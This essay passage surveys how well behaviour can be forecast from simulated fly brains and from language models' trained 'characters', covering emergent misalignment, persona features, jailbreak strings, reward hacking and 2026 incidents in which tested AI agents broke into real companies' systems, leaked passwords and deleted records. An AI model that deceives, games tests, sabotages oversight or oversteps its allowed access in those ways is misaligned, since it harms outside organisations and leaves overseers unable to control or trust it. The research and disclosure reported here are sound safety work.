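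In their largest test, researchers switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time, in a simulated fly brain and in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%.

This is probably the source of the 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour that Futurism and others reported for the model. Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy for all 164 predictions they could test, and 84% without the 106 just described. All three figures are for predictions about what particular neurons do in a few circuits, not about how a fly will behave.

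The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no effect" on the proboscis would have been right 87% of the time. The Brier score gives a fairer comparison. A forecaster who knew only that 14 of the 106 types of neuron have an effect would score 0.115. One who also knew the model's predictions, and how often each kind of prediction came true, would score 0.045, so the model removes about 60% of the error. The result also depends on how strongly the researchers stimulate the model neurons. When they quadrupled the stimulation rate, the model wrongly predicted an effect for five more types.

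Some of its successes were surprising. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to food with a little salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. In a real brain, many neurons are already active, and inhibiting one can let others fire. This may be why the model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. The model also missed the effect of a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. Usnea therefore probably relies on neuropeptides,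 chemical signals that the model leaves out.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked towards some banana, stopped to clean off dust, then walked on and ate, while a display showed neurons lighting up. The announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years.

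Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was far more modest, describing the fly as a combination of existing parts. The brain was the model that Shiu, who now worked at Eon, had built with his colleagues. A second published model supplied the visual system's activity, which Eon called "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected the fly's behaviour. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints.

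Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed information between brain and body. Virtual dust or sugar switched on the matching sensory neurons, and the program then read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Of the few that the program read, two steered the virtual fly and another set its forward speed. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then calculated the leg movements. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body.

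Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that a body like this can hide almost any fault in the simulated brain. If the controllers can already produce walking and grooming, a badly timed signal from the brain still results in a normal step, and even a random signal could result in movement that looks like a fly's. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued that a real test would examine whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

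The objection about the body seems right. Researchers at the Janelia research campus had already built a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary neural network trained on the movements of real flies (*Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*), so lifelike movement is poor evidence of a copied brain. Eon could find out how much the connectome contributed by rerunning its demonstration with shuffled connections, as Shiu and colleagues did with MN9.

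Eon conceded that its model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the demonstration did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour. Andregg defended the word "upload" by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. The Carboncopies Foundation held that a model without a particular fly's memories and connection strengths is generic, however good it is. People who relied on the headline would have badly overestimated how well anyone can predict a fly's behaviour from its brain.

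### A connectome that includes the body

Eon's model also left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A connectome published in *Nature* in June 2026 suggests that this is a serious omission. An international team mapped the brain and nerve cord of one adult female fly and identified which muscles and organs the neurons connect to. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that most neurons controlling a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. For example, sensory cells in the throat have the greatest influence on the throat's motor neurons.

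Weaker long-range connections link these local loops, and the central brain influences them only weakly. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist on the team, suggests that the central brain may act as a supervisor and that the loops drive most actions. If so, a forecaster with a perfect model of the brain alone would miss much of what produces a fly's movements. However, the team estimated each neuron's influence by simulating how signals spread through the wiring. Researchers have found cases in flies and worms where wiring and function do not match, so experiments still have to test the loops.

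### What the models lack

The fly model's trouble with Usnea is common because most models leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and neuropeptides change how whole groups of neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of such chemicals, so modellers could not include most of them accurately.

Researchers also rarely have the wiring and the activity of the same animal. They usually map the wiring of one animal and record the activity of others, then hope the differences don't matter. The ZAPBench fish should be an exception, because the team that recorded its activity also preserved and imaged its brain. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome within about a year. The connectome would let modellers check whether an animal's wiring predicts that same animal's activity.

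It may never be possible to record the activity of every neuron in a large brain. Researchers can take as long as they need to image a preserved brain, but they have to record activity from a living animal, and physical limits may cap how many neurons they can record at once. The current maximum in mice is about a million, or roughly 1% of the brain. Anyone emulating a human brain would probably have to work out what most neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody can yet do this reliably. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail for emulation is also only about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

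Researchers have no agreed test of how faithfully a model reproduces an animal. One group counts correct predictions about feeding, another measures how many seconds ahead its model can forecast, and a third presents a video. Zanichelli and colleagues call for tests that combine neural activity, behaviour in a body and responses to interference. Without such tests, a forecaster cannot compare two models of the same animal or judge when one is accurate enough to rely on.

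### Predicting a brain without copying it

Many neuroscientists now take an approach closer to the language model trained on a diary. They train a large neural network on brain recordings to predict new ones, without trying to reproduce the brain's internal causes. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta released one this year, which Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* describes as a predictive model of how the human brain processes complex stimuli. Stanford plans to spend five years collecting data for another, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

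Some of these models can also simulate interference. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, introduced a model of the human visual system trained on brain scans. It predicts how the visual areas will respond to any picture, and how disturbing one area would change the others. Its simulated disturbances matched the correlations between the real areas more closely than a simpler model's did. But nobody had disturbed the real areas. As in the example of neurons A and B, several models could fit the same correlations and still predict different effects when someone intervenes.

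*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences appeared when researchers used the models to design images intended to control how neurons fired, then showed those images to monkeys. A forecaster choosing among the models by ordinary predictive accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the better ones.

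In *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. *Why neural foundation models work*, in The Transmitter, raises the concern that models with so many parameters may never yield anything as simple as Newton's laws. Another concern is that a model can match brain activity well for uninteresting reasons. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Mesgarani (2026) found that simple features of speech, such as its sounds and grammar, accounted for most of the match between AI speech models and the brain, although the models also captured some meaning that the simpler acoustic features could not explain.

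Explanation matters to a forecaster mainly in unfamiliar situations. A model may be excellent at predicting how people's brains respond to films but give little reason for confidence about how a copied person would behave when run a thousand times faster.

### From flies to human values

The fly results support one part of the case for emulation, that wiring contains a great deal of information about behaviour. Shiu and colleagues could predict which cells make a fly eat using identical model neurons and one tuned number. Such a crude copy could easily have done nothing recognisable.

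The models are weakest at reproducing the internal states closest to an animal's motives, such as hunger. A real fly's response to food depends on whether it is hungry. Flies become more aggressive in isolation, and a female that has just mated loses interest in males for a while, partly because of proteins in the seminal fluid. The fly model can correctly predict how a fly eats, but it has no hunger or hormones and cannot learn, so it responds to sugar in the same way before and after a meal.

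A human emulation with similar omissions might keep a person's skills but lose what they cared about, which is the outcome Eth and Bostrom fear from an imperfect copy. There is still little evidence for this. Missing chemistry can damage abilities too, as Usnea showed, and no experiment has established whether motives or skills fail first as a copy gets worse. Researchers could start to test this by removing details from a good animal model one at a time and recording which predictions fail.

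The model's successes are also evidence about what flies have in common, since the connectome came from one fly and the experiments used others. Evidence of this kind may be enough to predict values that nearly all people share, such as some concern for their children, but not whether an emulation will resemble a kind person or a cruel one, which a forecaster relying on inheritance needs to know.

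Flies offer a modest way to study this, because genetically identical flies still have individual habits. Some prefer to turn left and others right, and the preference lasts for days. A researcher could record a fly's habits, map its brain and ask colleagues who had not seen the recordings to predict the habits from the map. If they could not tell which way the fly prefers to turn, there would be little reason to trust a prediction of a person's character from a brain scan.

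## Experiments on the character of language-trained models

Character may be easier to predict in a language model than in a copied brain. People are used to judging a writer, or somebody in a novel, from a few pages. They could use that skill on a system that learned from human writing, if it behaves like a writer or character from that text. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving language models small amounts of unusual training and checking whether the new behaviour is consistent in the way one person's would be.

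### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, is the fullest statement of the idea. It starts with what a language model needs in order to predict a story. Suppose that Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict the next sentence well, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. The paper argues that pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate a huge number of personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read.

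Much of this idea is older. In 2022 Jacob Andreas and a writer known as janus each described language models as simulators of many characters, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues took up the view in 2023. Marks and colleagues claim no originality, but they name the idea and give a rule for predicting the effects of training. A training example consists of an input and the answer that the model learns to give. Training on it should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that input.

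In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late 19th century. A person who uses those names is more likely to be living in the 19th century, although the names themselves imply nothing about the number of states.

Some odd behaviour outside experiments also fits the idea that language models draw on human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either reply, but a model that draws on human characters could easily produce both. These anecdotes are hand-picked, and they show only that the Assistant sometimes takes on traits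 of human characters.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known test concerns emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Jan Betley and others published in 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on answers to programming requests. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

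Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. One used the same requests but gave secure code as answers. The other used the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The misalignment therefore depended on training with insecure code that users had not asked for.

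How often the effect appears depends a good deal on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on the same insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

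Training on bad advice seems to trigger broad misalignment more strongly than training on bad code. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All of these datasets caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers on the same subjects caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which bad training data led a model with only 14 billion parameters to give misaligned answers 40% of the time. The size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found may therefore apply only to code.

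Training on bad advice still has inconsistent effects on small models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The researchers think the ordinary chat they mixed into the training data suppressed the effect in the others.

### Why asking for the code removes the effect

The control with the teaching request makes sense if training works roughly like Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose that, before the extra training, the odds that the Assistant is a malicious character and not an ordinary one are 1 to 99. A malicious character slips a flaw into code half the time and an ordinary one does so 1% of the time, so an unrequested flaw is 50 times as likely from the malicious character. This number is the likelihood ratio, and

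new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1/99) × 50 = 50/99

The probability of a malicious character is then 50/149, or about 34%. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters will supply it, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 99, and the probability stays at 1%.

Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in the school play. Developers already use the same principle in inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

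The arithmetic gets the direction right but isn't a reliable forecast of the rate. Two independent examples with a ratio of 50 would raise the probability to 96%, and a few more would make it a near certainty, but GPT-4o still gave mostly harmless answers after training on 6,000. The examples may provide much weaker evidence than 50 to 1, or largely repeat one another. A malicious character also need not be malicious in every reply.

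GPT-4o does not seem to add up evidence as a good Bayesian would. Wang and colleagues took the model after it had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 batches, or 140 examples, the misalignment had almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. If every example counted equally, 140 good ones could hardly outweigh 6,000 bad ones, so recent training must count for much more.

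The timing of the effect is easier to reconcile with updating. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem. In one large model, misalignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then rose sharply. Odds that grow at a steady rate can produce this pattern. If they start at 1 to 99 and double every four steps, the probability is only 4% after 8 steps but 91% after 40.

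The misalignment can come back, which is harder for the simple account to explain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had asked for. It behaved well on standard questions, consistent with the ratio of 1. But when they put the same questions inside a request that mentioned preparing class materials, as some of the training requests had, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the same wording, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

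In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's replies were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip. The training seems to have produced one character for most conversations and another for conversations about the sea. A forecaster therefore has to ask what sort of character would give a particular answer in a particular context, and a safety test that never mentions fish would make the model look safer than it is.

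### Prediction or hindsight

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and it then became a main support for the persona selection model, so it cannot also count as a successful forecast by that model. The model could also have explained the opposite result, in which GPT-4o became sloppy but stayed kind, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Suppose the starting probabilities are 1% for a malicious programmer, 9% for a careless one and 90% for a careful one, and these programmers write flawed code 50%, 50% and 1% of the time, respectively. After one flawed answer, the probability of carelessness is 76% and the probability of malice is only 8%.

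Even so, the probability of malice rises in both versions, from 1% to 34% in one and to 8% in the other. A forecaster using the rule could have predicted some increase in malicious behaviour, but not whether it would be large enough to notice. The forecaster could also reasonably have predicted more sloppiness.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a prediction that was not already known to be true. If post-training selects characters learned in pre-training, the original pre-trained model should recognise traces of a character that nobody else can see. Amram told a small post-trained model that it secretly wished to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about getting too much change in a shop. Amram removed every answer that looked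 at all suspicious.

The matching pre-trained model then scored each remaining answer *x* twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant (A) and once after a neutral description (B):

score = log P(*x* | A) − log P(*x* | B)

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the example above. One answer gives little evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The total was higher for the secretly harmful assistant in 94% of comparisons between a set of its answers and a set from an ordinary assistant. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 which assistant had written the answers, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. The post-trained model that had written them did worse, at 36%.

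This is better evidence than an explanation after the fact, but it supports only part of the theory. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the hidden characters came from instructions, not training. The method also requires somebody to suggest the right character first. When the assistants wrote number sequences instead of advice, the pre-trained model could not tell a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

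### Traces of characters inside the network

If training selects an existing character, the network should contain signs of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked out the features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

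The feature with the greatest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, which also fits the rule, since terrible advice is often meant as a joke.

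Monitoring the toxic persona feature could also have warned a forecaster of misalignment before tests of behaviour did. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the tests found no misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and that finding an unknown kind would be harder.

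In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the texts that most activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Marks and colleagues report two other findings about ordinary behaviour. Runjin Chen and colleagues identified persona vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or flattery. Instructions and training move a model along the same directions, which suggests that both work by changing the character. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. The axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent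 human characters of that kind. Emotional conversations can push a model away from the Assistant's end, and its behaviour then becomes less like the Assistant's.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that researchers can read emotion from a model's internal activity as accurately before post-training as after it. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be biased, because people probably recognise features that come from human text more easily. Anything alien that a model learned in post-training could therefore go unnoticed.

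The evidence is mixed on whether all misaligned models share one internal cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Of the five network components that contributed most to misalignment, three were in the same places in every model. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found little evidence of any stable internal sign of misalignment, and reported that minor properties of the data could make misalignment appear or disappear. The similarity in the first study may come partly from its data, since all three datasets consist of requests for advice followed by bad answers.

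### Descriptions of AI in the training text

The persona selection model implies that the Assistant, being an AI, will draw on the AIs in its training text, many of which are bad role models. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips". The paperclip goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, including Bostrom's, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

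The opening words required a secret, and the model supplied the most familiar one, so the example doesn't show that Claude had such a goal. But a model that can play a villain when prompted to might also do so in a situation that only resembles the start of such a story.

In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested the influence of such text. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice's group increased the share of pre-training text that described AI behaving badly, the resulting assistant behaved worse. More descriptions of AI behaving well made it behave better. This is stronger evidence than the paperclips because the researchers changed the text and then observed the result, and because the effect survived post-training.

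Developers can also try to shape a model's character by changing what its training text says about AI. Anthropic has trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs, and Marks and colleagues think that this matters most for traits that few human characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off. The influence of training text also makes forecasting harder, because its description of AI changes from one generation of models to the next. That description now includes earlier chatbots and predictions of how AI will behave.

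### Human-like biases

If models pick up human character from text, they may pick up human weaknesses too. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapted a 1972 sociology experiment on how people defer to those of higher status. Two copies of a small OpenAI model rated the sentiment of the same film review. Each then received the other's status and rating and could revise its own rating.

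One copy was labelled a senior expert and team leader, and the other a junior trainee. The junior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior copy in 24%. Since the two copies were identical, the labels caused the whole difference, which was in the direction we would expect from people in an office.

The same experience would have been misleading when the partners differed in ability. Status can override competence among people, so a group may follow a confident boss who is wrong. Barkett paired the model with an older, weaker model and gave the weaker one the senior label. Status then made no difference, and both models deferred about 75% of the time. When the stronger model had the senior label, it deferred in 37% of trials and the weaker one in 78%.

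The first result may also reflect reasonable deference rather than bias, since the label "senior expert" is information about who is likely to be right. A label with no bearing on film reviews, such as a grand surname, would better test whether a model has absorbed human snobbery. The models were small and were tested on one simple task, so today's best models may not behave the same way.

### Behaviour that fits no character

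Language models also do things that hardly any person would. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at advanced mathematics, and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its private reasoning contained the correct answer, but it first answered that the equation was false, then corrected itself and apologised.

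Marks and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing a character from its author. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. Similarly, a model may simulate a competent assistant badly. The contradiction about 3 + 5 might come from combining two habits, saying "no" to what look like trick questions and being helpful about arithmetic. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona selection model hard to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could count as a failure of execution. It also means that a forecaster can at best predict what the Assistant will try to do, because whether it succeeds depends on the network.

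Responses to meaningless text are also hard to explain by a model's character. Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of jumbled words that make a model comply with harmful requests, but adding gibberish to a request would not make any character more willing to help a criminal. Marks and colleagues compare using these strings to getting the author drunk. The string forces the reply to begin with something like "Sure", after which the model is most likely to continue helping.

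Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. The model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question came in the same unusual format as those answers. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This nearly always stopped the behaviour in tests without the instruction. But the behaviour often returned when they told the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character. The model seems to have responded to the familiar words rather than their meaning, although results varied a lot between training runs.

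### Forecasts that leave character out

Some researchers think that the talk of characters is unnecessary. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted where misalignment would appear using only a model's internal activity before the bad training. They recorded the activity that each training prompt produced and averaged it to find the centre of the training data. They did the same for several hundred test prompts and measured how far each was from that centre:

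distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. After the training, prompts close to the centre got the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before the training, distance and harmfulness were almost unrelated.

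This forecast was made before anyone could observe the behaviour, and it is more specific than any derived from the persona selection model. It is probably less accurate for a single prompt than the figure suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the part of the network that performed best.

They also compared these models with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models' harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance, so bad training does not just activate a general evil persona. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, though the content stayed the same. In one model, removing the internal direction linked to insecure code raised the misalignment of a version trained on bad medical advice from 4.5% to 15.3%.

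A supporter of the persona selection model could reply that the training produced a villain who appears only in some contexts, like the one who appears on fishing trips. That may be true, but a theory that can add a new character for each context is hard to refute unless it specifies the contexts beforehand. At present, distance predicts those contexts better than the theory does.

Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and distance did not predict these changes. Li and colleagues got better predictions, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, from a formula fitted to the misaligned models' own answers, which were available only after the bad training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used internal activity from before the training, and could account for 20 to 50% of the variation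 in how well models behaved on different questions afterwards. They too had to fit their formula to scores from models that had already gone through the training.

The distance between a test question and the training requests does not show whether the training was good or bad. In Betley's experiment, the secure and insecure datasets contained the same requests, so their centres are identical and every test question is equally far from both. A forecast based only on distance would have been the same for a model that stayed harmless and one that praised Nazis. The persona rule is based on the answers as well as the requests, so it separates the two models and helps to predict what kind of change to expect. Distance helps to predict where that change will show.

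Neither explanation yet predicts the details of how a model will misbehave. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and separately scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers also point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, so nobody has been able to test the explanations against one another.

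### A masked alien or a simulation engine

Even a perfect understanding of the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system's behaviour if something else in the network had its own aims. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In the first, the network is an alien that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In the second, the network is a simulation engine that has no more purpose than the laws of physics, and only the characters it simulates have aims. If the first view is right, years of good behaviour by the Assistant are weak evidence about what the system will do when the stakes change. If the second is right, a forecaster needs to understand only the Assistant.

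There is some evidence against both extremes. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the request were a fragment of a data file instead of writing a poem, much as a pure text predictor would. This is some evidence that the model is not an alien with settled goals, since such an alien would presumably pursue them outside chats too.

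In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide whether they asked for a harmless sum or for help poisoning a city's water, and the model had to continue the user's message. It wrote that the coin had come up for the harmless task 88% of the time and for the poisoning 1% of the time. The version without post-training was about equally likely to write either outcome. A neutral engine would have no reason to favour one. The Assistant's preferences may simply have affected what the model wrote for the user, but even then the engine is not entirely neutral.

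Between the extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, Bob would honestly say that he didn't know, so the system would deceive its users although neither character was lying. A forecaster who had studied both characters and found them truthful would wrongly expect the system to be truthful too.

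Behaviour alone often can't settle which view is right. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices, and it lied in negotiations to cut its costs. The model might be an alien pursuing a score, or it might equally be playing a character, since human managers under pressure to raise profits have done the same things. Picturing the Assistant as an ambitious manager would have led to a good forecast, and picturing it as a kind and honest helper to a bad one. The persona selection model does not specify which of these characters an instruction to maximise profit will bring out, so a forecaster could not have used it to choose between them.

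Reinforcement learning could make a language model's character matter less. AlphaZero, which learned Go by trial and error, had no human character to draw on. The more of its ability a language model gains this way, the less reason we have to expect it to have human-like motives. So far, characters have not disappeared under such training. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini using only a score that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. It sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so the training probably brought out a character that was already there.

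Wang and colleagues got a more mixed result when they trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model never gave a misaligned answer on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. One would expect roughly this behaviour from a character who cheats but is not otherwise malicious, and also from a system that has learned which tricks are rewarded but has no character.

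Marks and colleagues are unsure whether models will continue to resemble human characters. They suggest that the resemblance might weaken if developers train models for very unfamiliar settings, such as directly operating equipment in hundreds of factories. Although post-training grew a great deal in 2025, they did not notice their account becoming a worse guide to how Claude behaves. But they based this on the impressions of people who work with the models every day, not on measurement, and Marks and colleagues consider it plausible that the account will become much less useful.

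## What deployed and tested frontier systems have done

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all acknowledged that AI models under test had broken into real organisations' computer systems. These incidents can test the arguments about character, goals and training in a way that most laboratory experiments cannot, because the models worked alone for hours on difficult tasks and ended up in situations nobody had planned.

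### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases involving different Claude models. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not specify which computers the model could attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. As is usual in such exercises, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

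Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model lost its practice target when the computer shut down on schedule, then broke into a stranger's system nearby. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but the quit command did not work. The model eventually broke into an outsider's computer.

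Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the four cases in July and treated them mainly as operational failures in which models mistook real systems for simulated ones. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks in any of the four cases.

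Meta's and Google's models also hacked other companies, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how to cheat on a test, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

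### Three explanations

One explanation is that the models behaved like a person with a false belief. A conscientious security tester who thinks that everything within reach is part of an exercise will attack it, and will stop when they learn otherwise. A forecaster using the persona selection model would expect this behaviour if the Assistant is a conscientious character.

Another explanation is that the models were reasoning towards a goal. An agent that wants the hidden information would treat passwords, money and internet access as means to it, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It would carry on after learning that its victims were real, unless this made success less likely. It would also resist being stopped and hide its actions from anyone who might interfere.

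The models may instead have been following habits learned in reinforcement learning, which rewards them for finishing tasks, often in simulated surroundings. A model could learn to keep trying and to act as if its surroundings were simulated, without acquiring a stable disposition for or against harming people. Its behaviour might then depend on details that would hardly matter to a person or to a system that plans towards a goal, such as how recently an instruction appeared.

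To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic took the records of three of the incidents, changed the model's input at particular points, and reran the model from there. In most of these reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside world.

### Changing what the model knew

In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation when it was acting on a real system. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. But during the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. An inability to recognise the evidence therefore does not explain the mistake.

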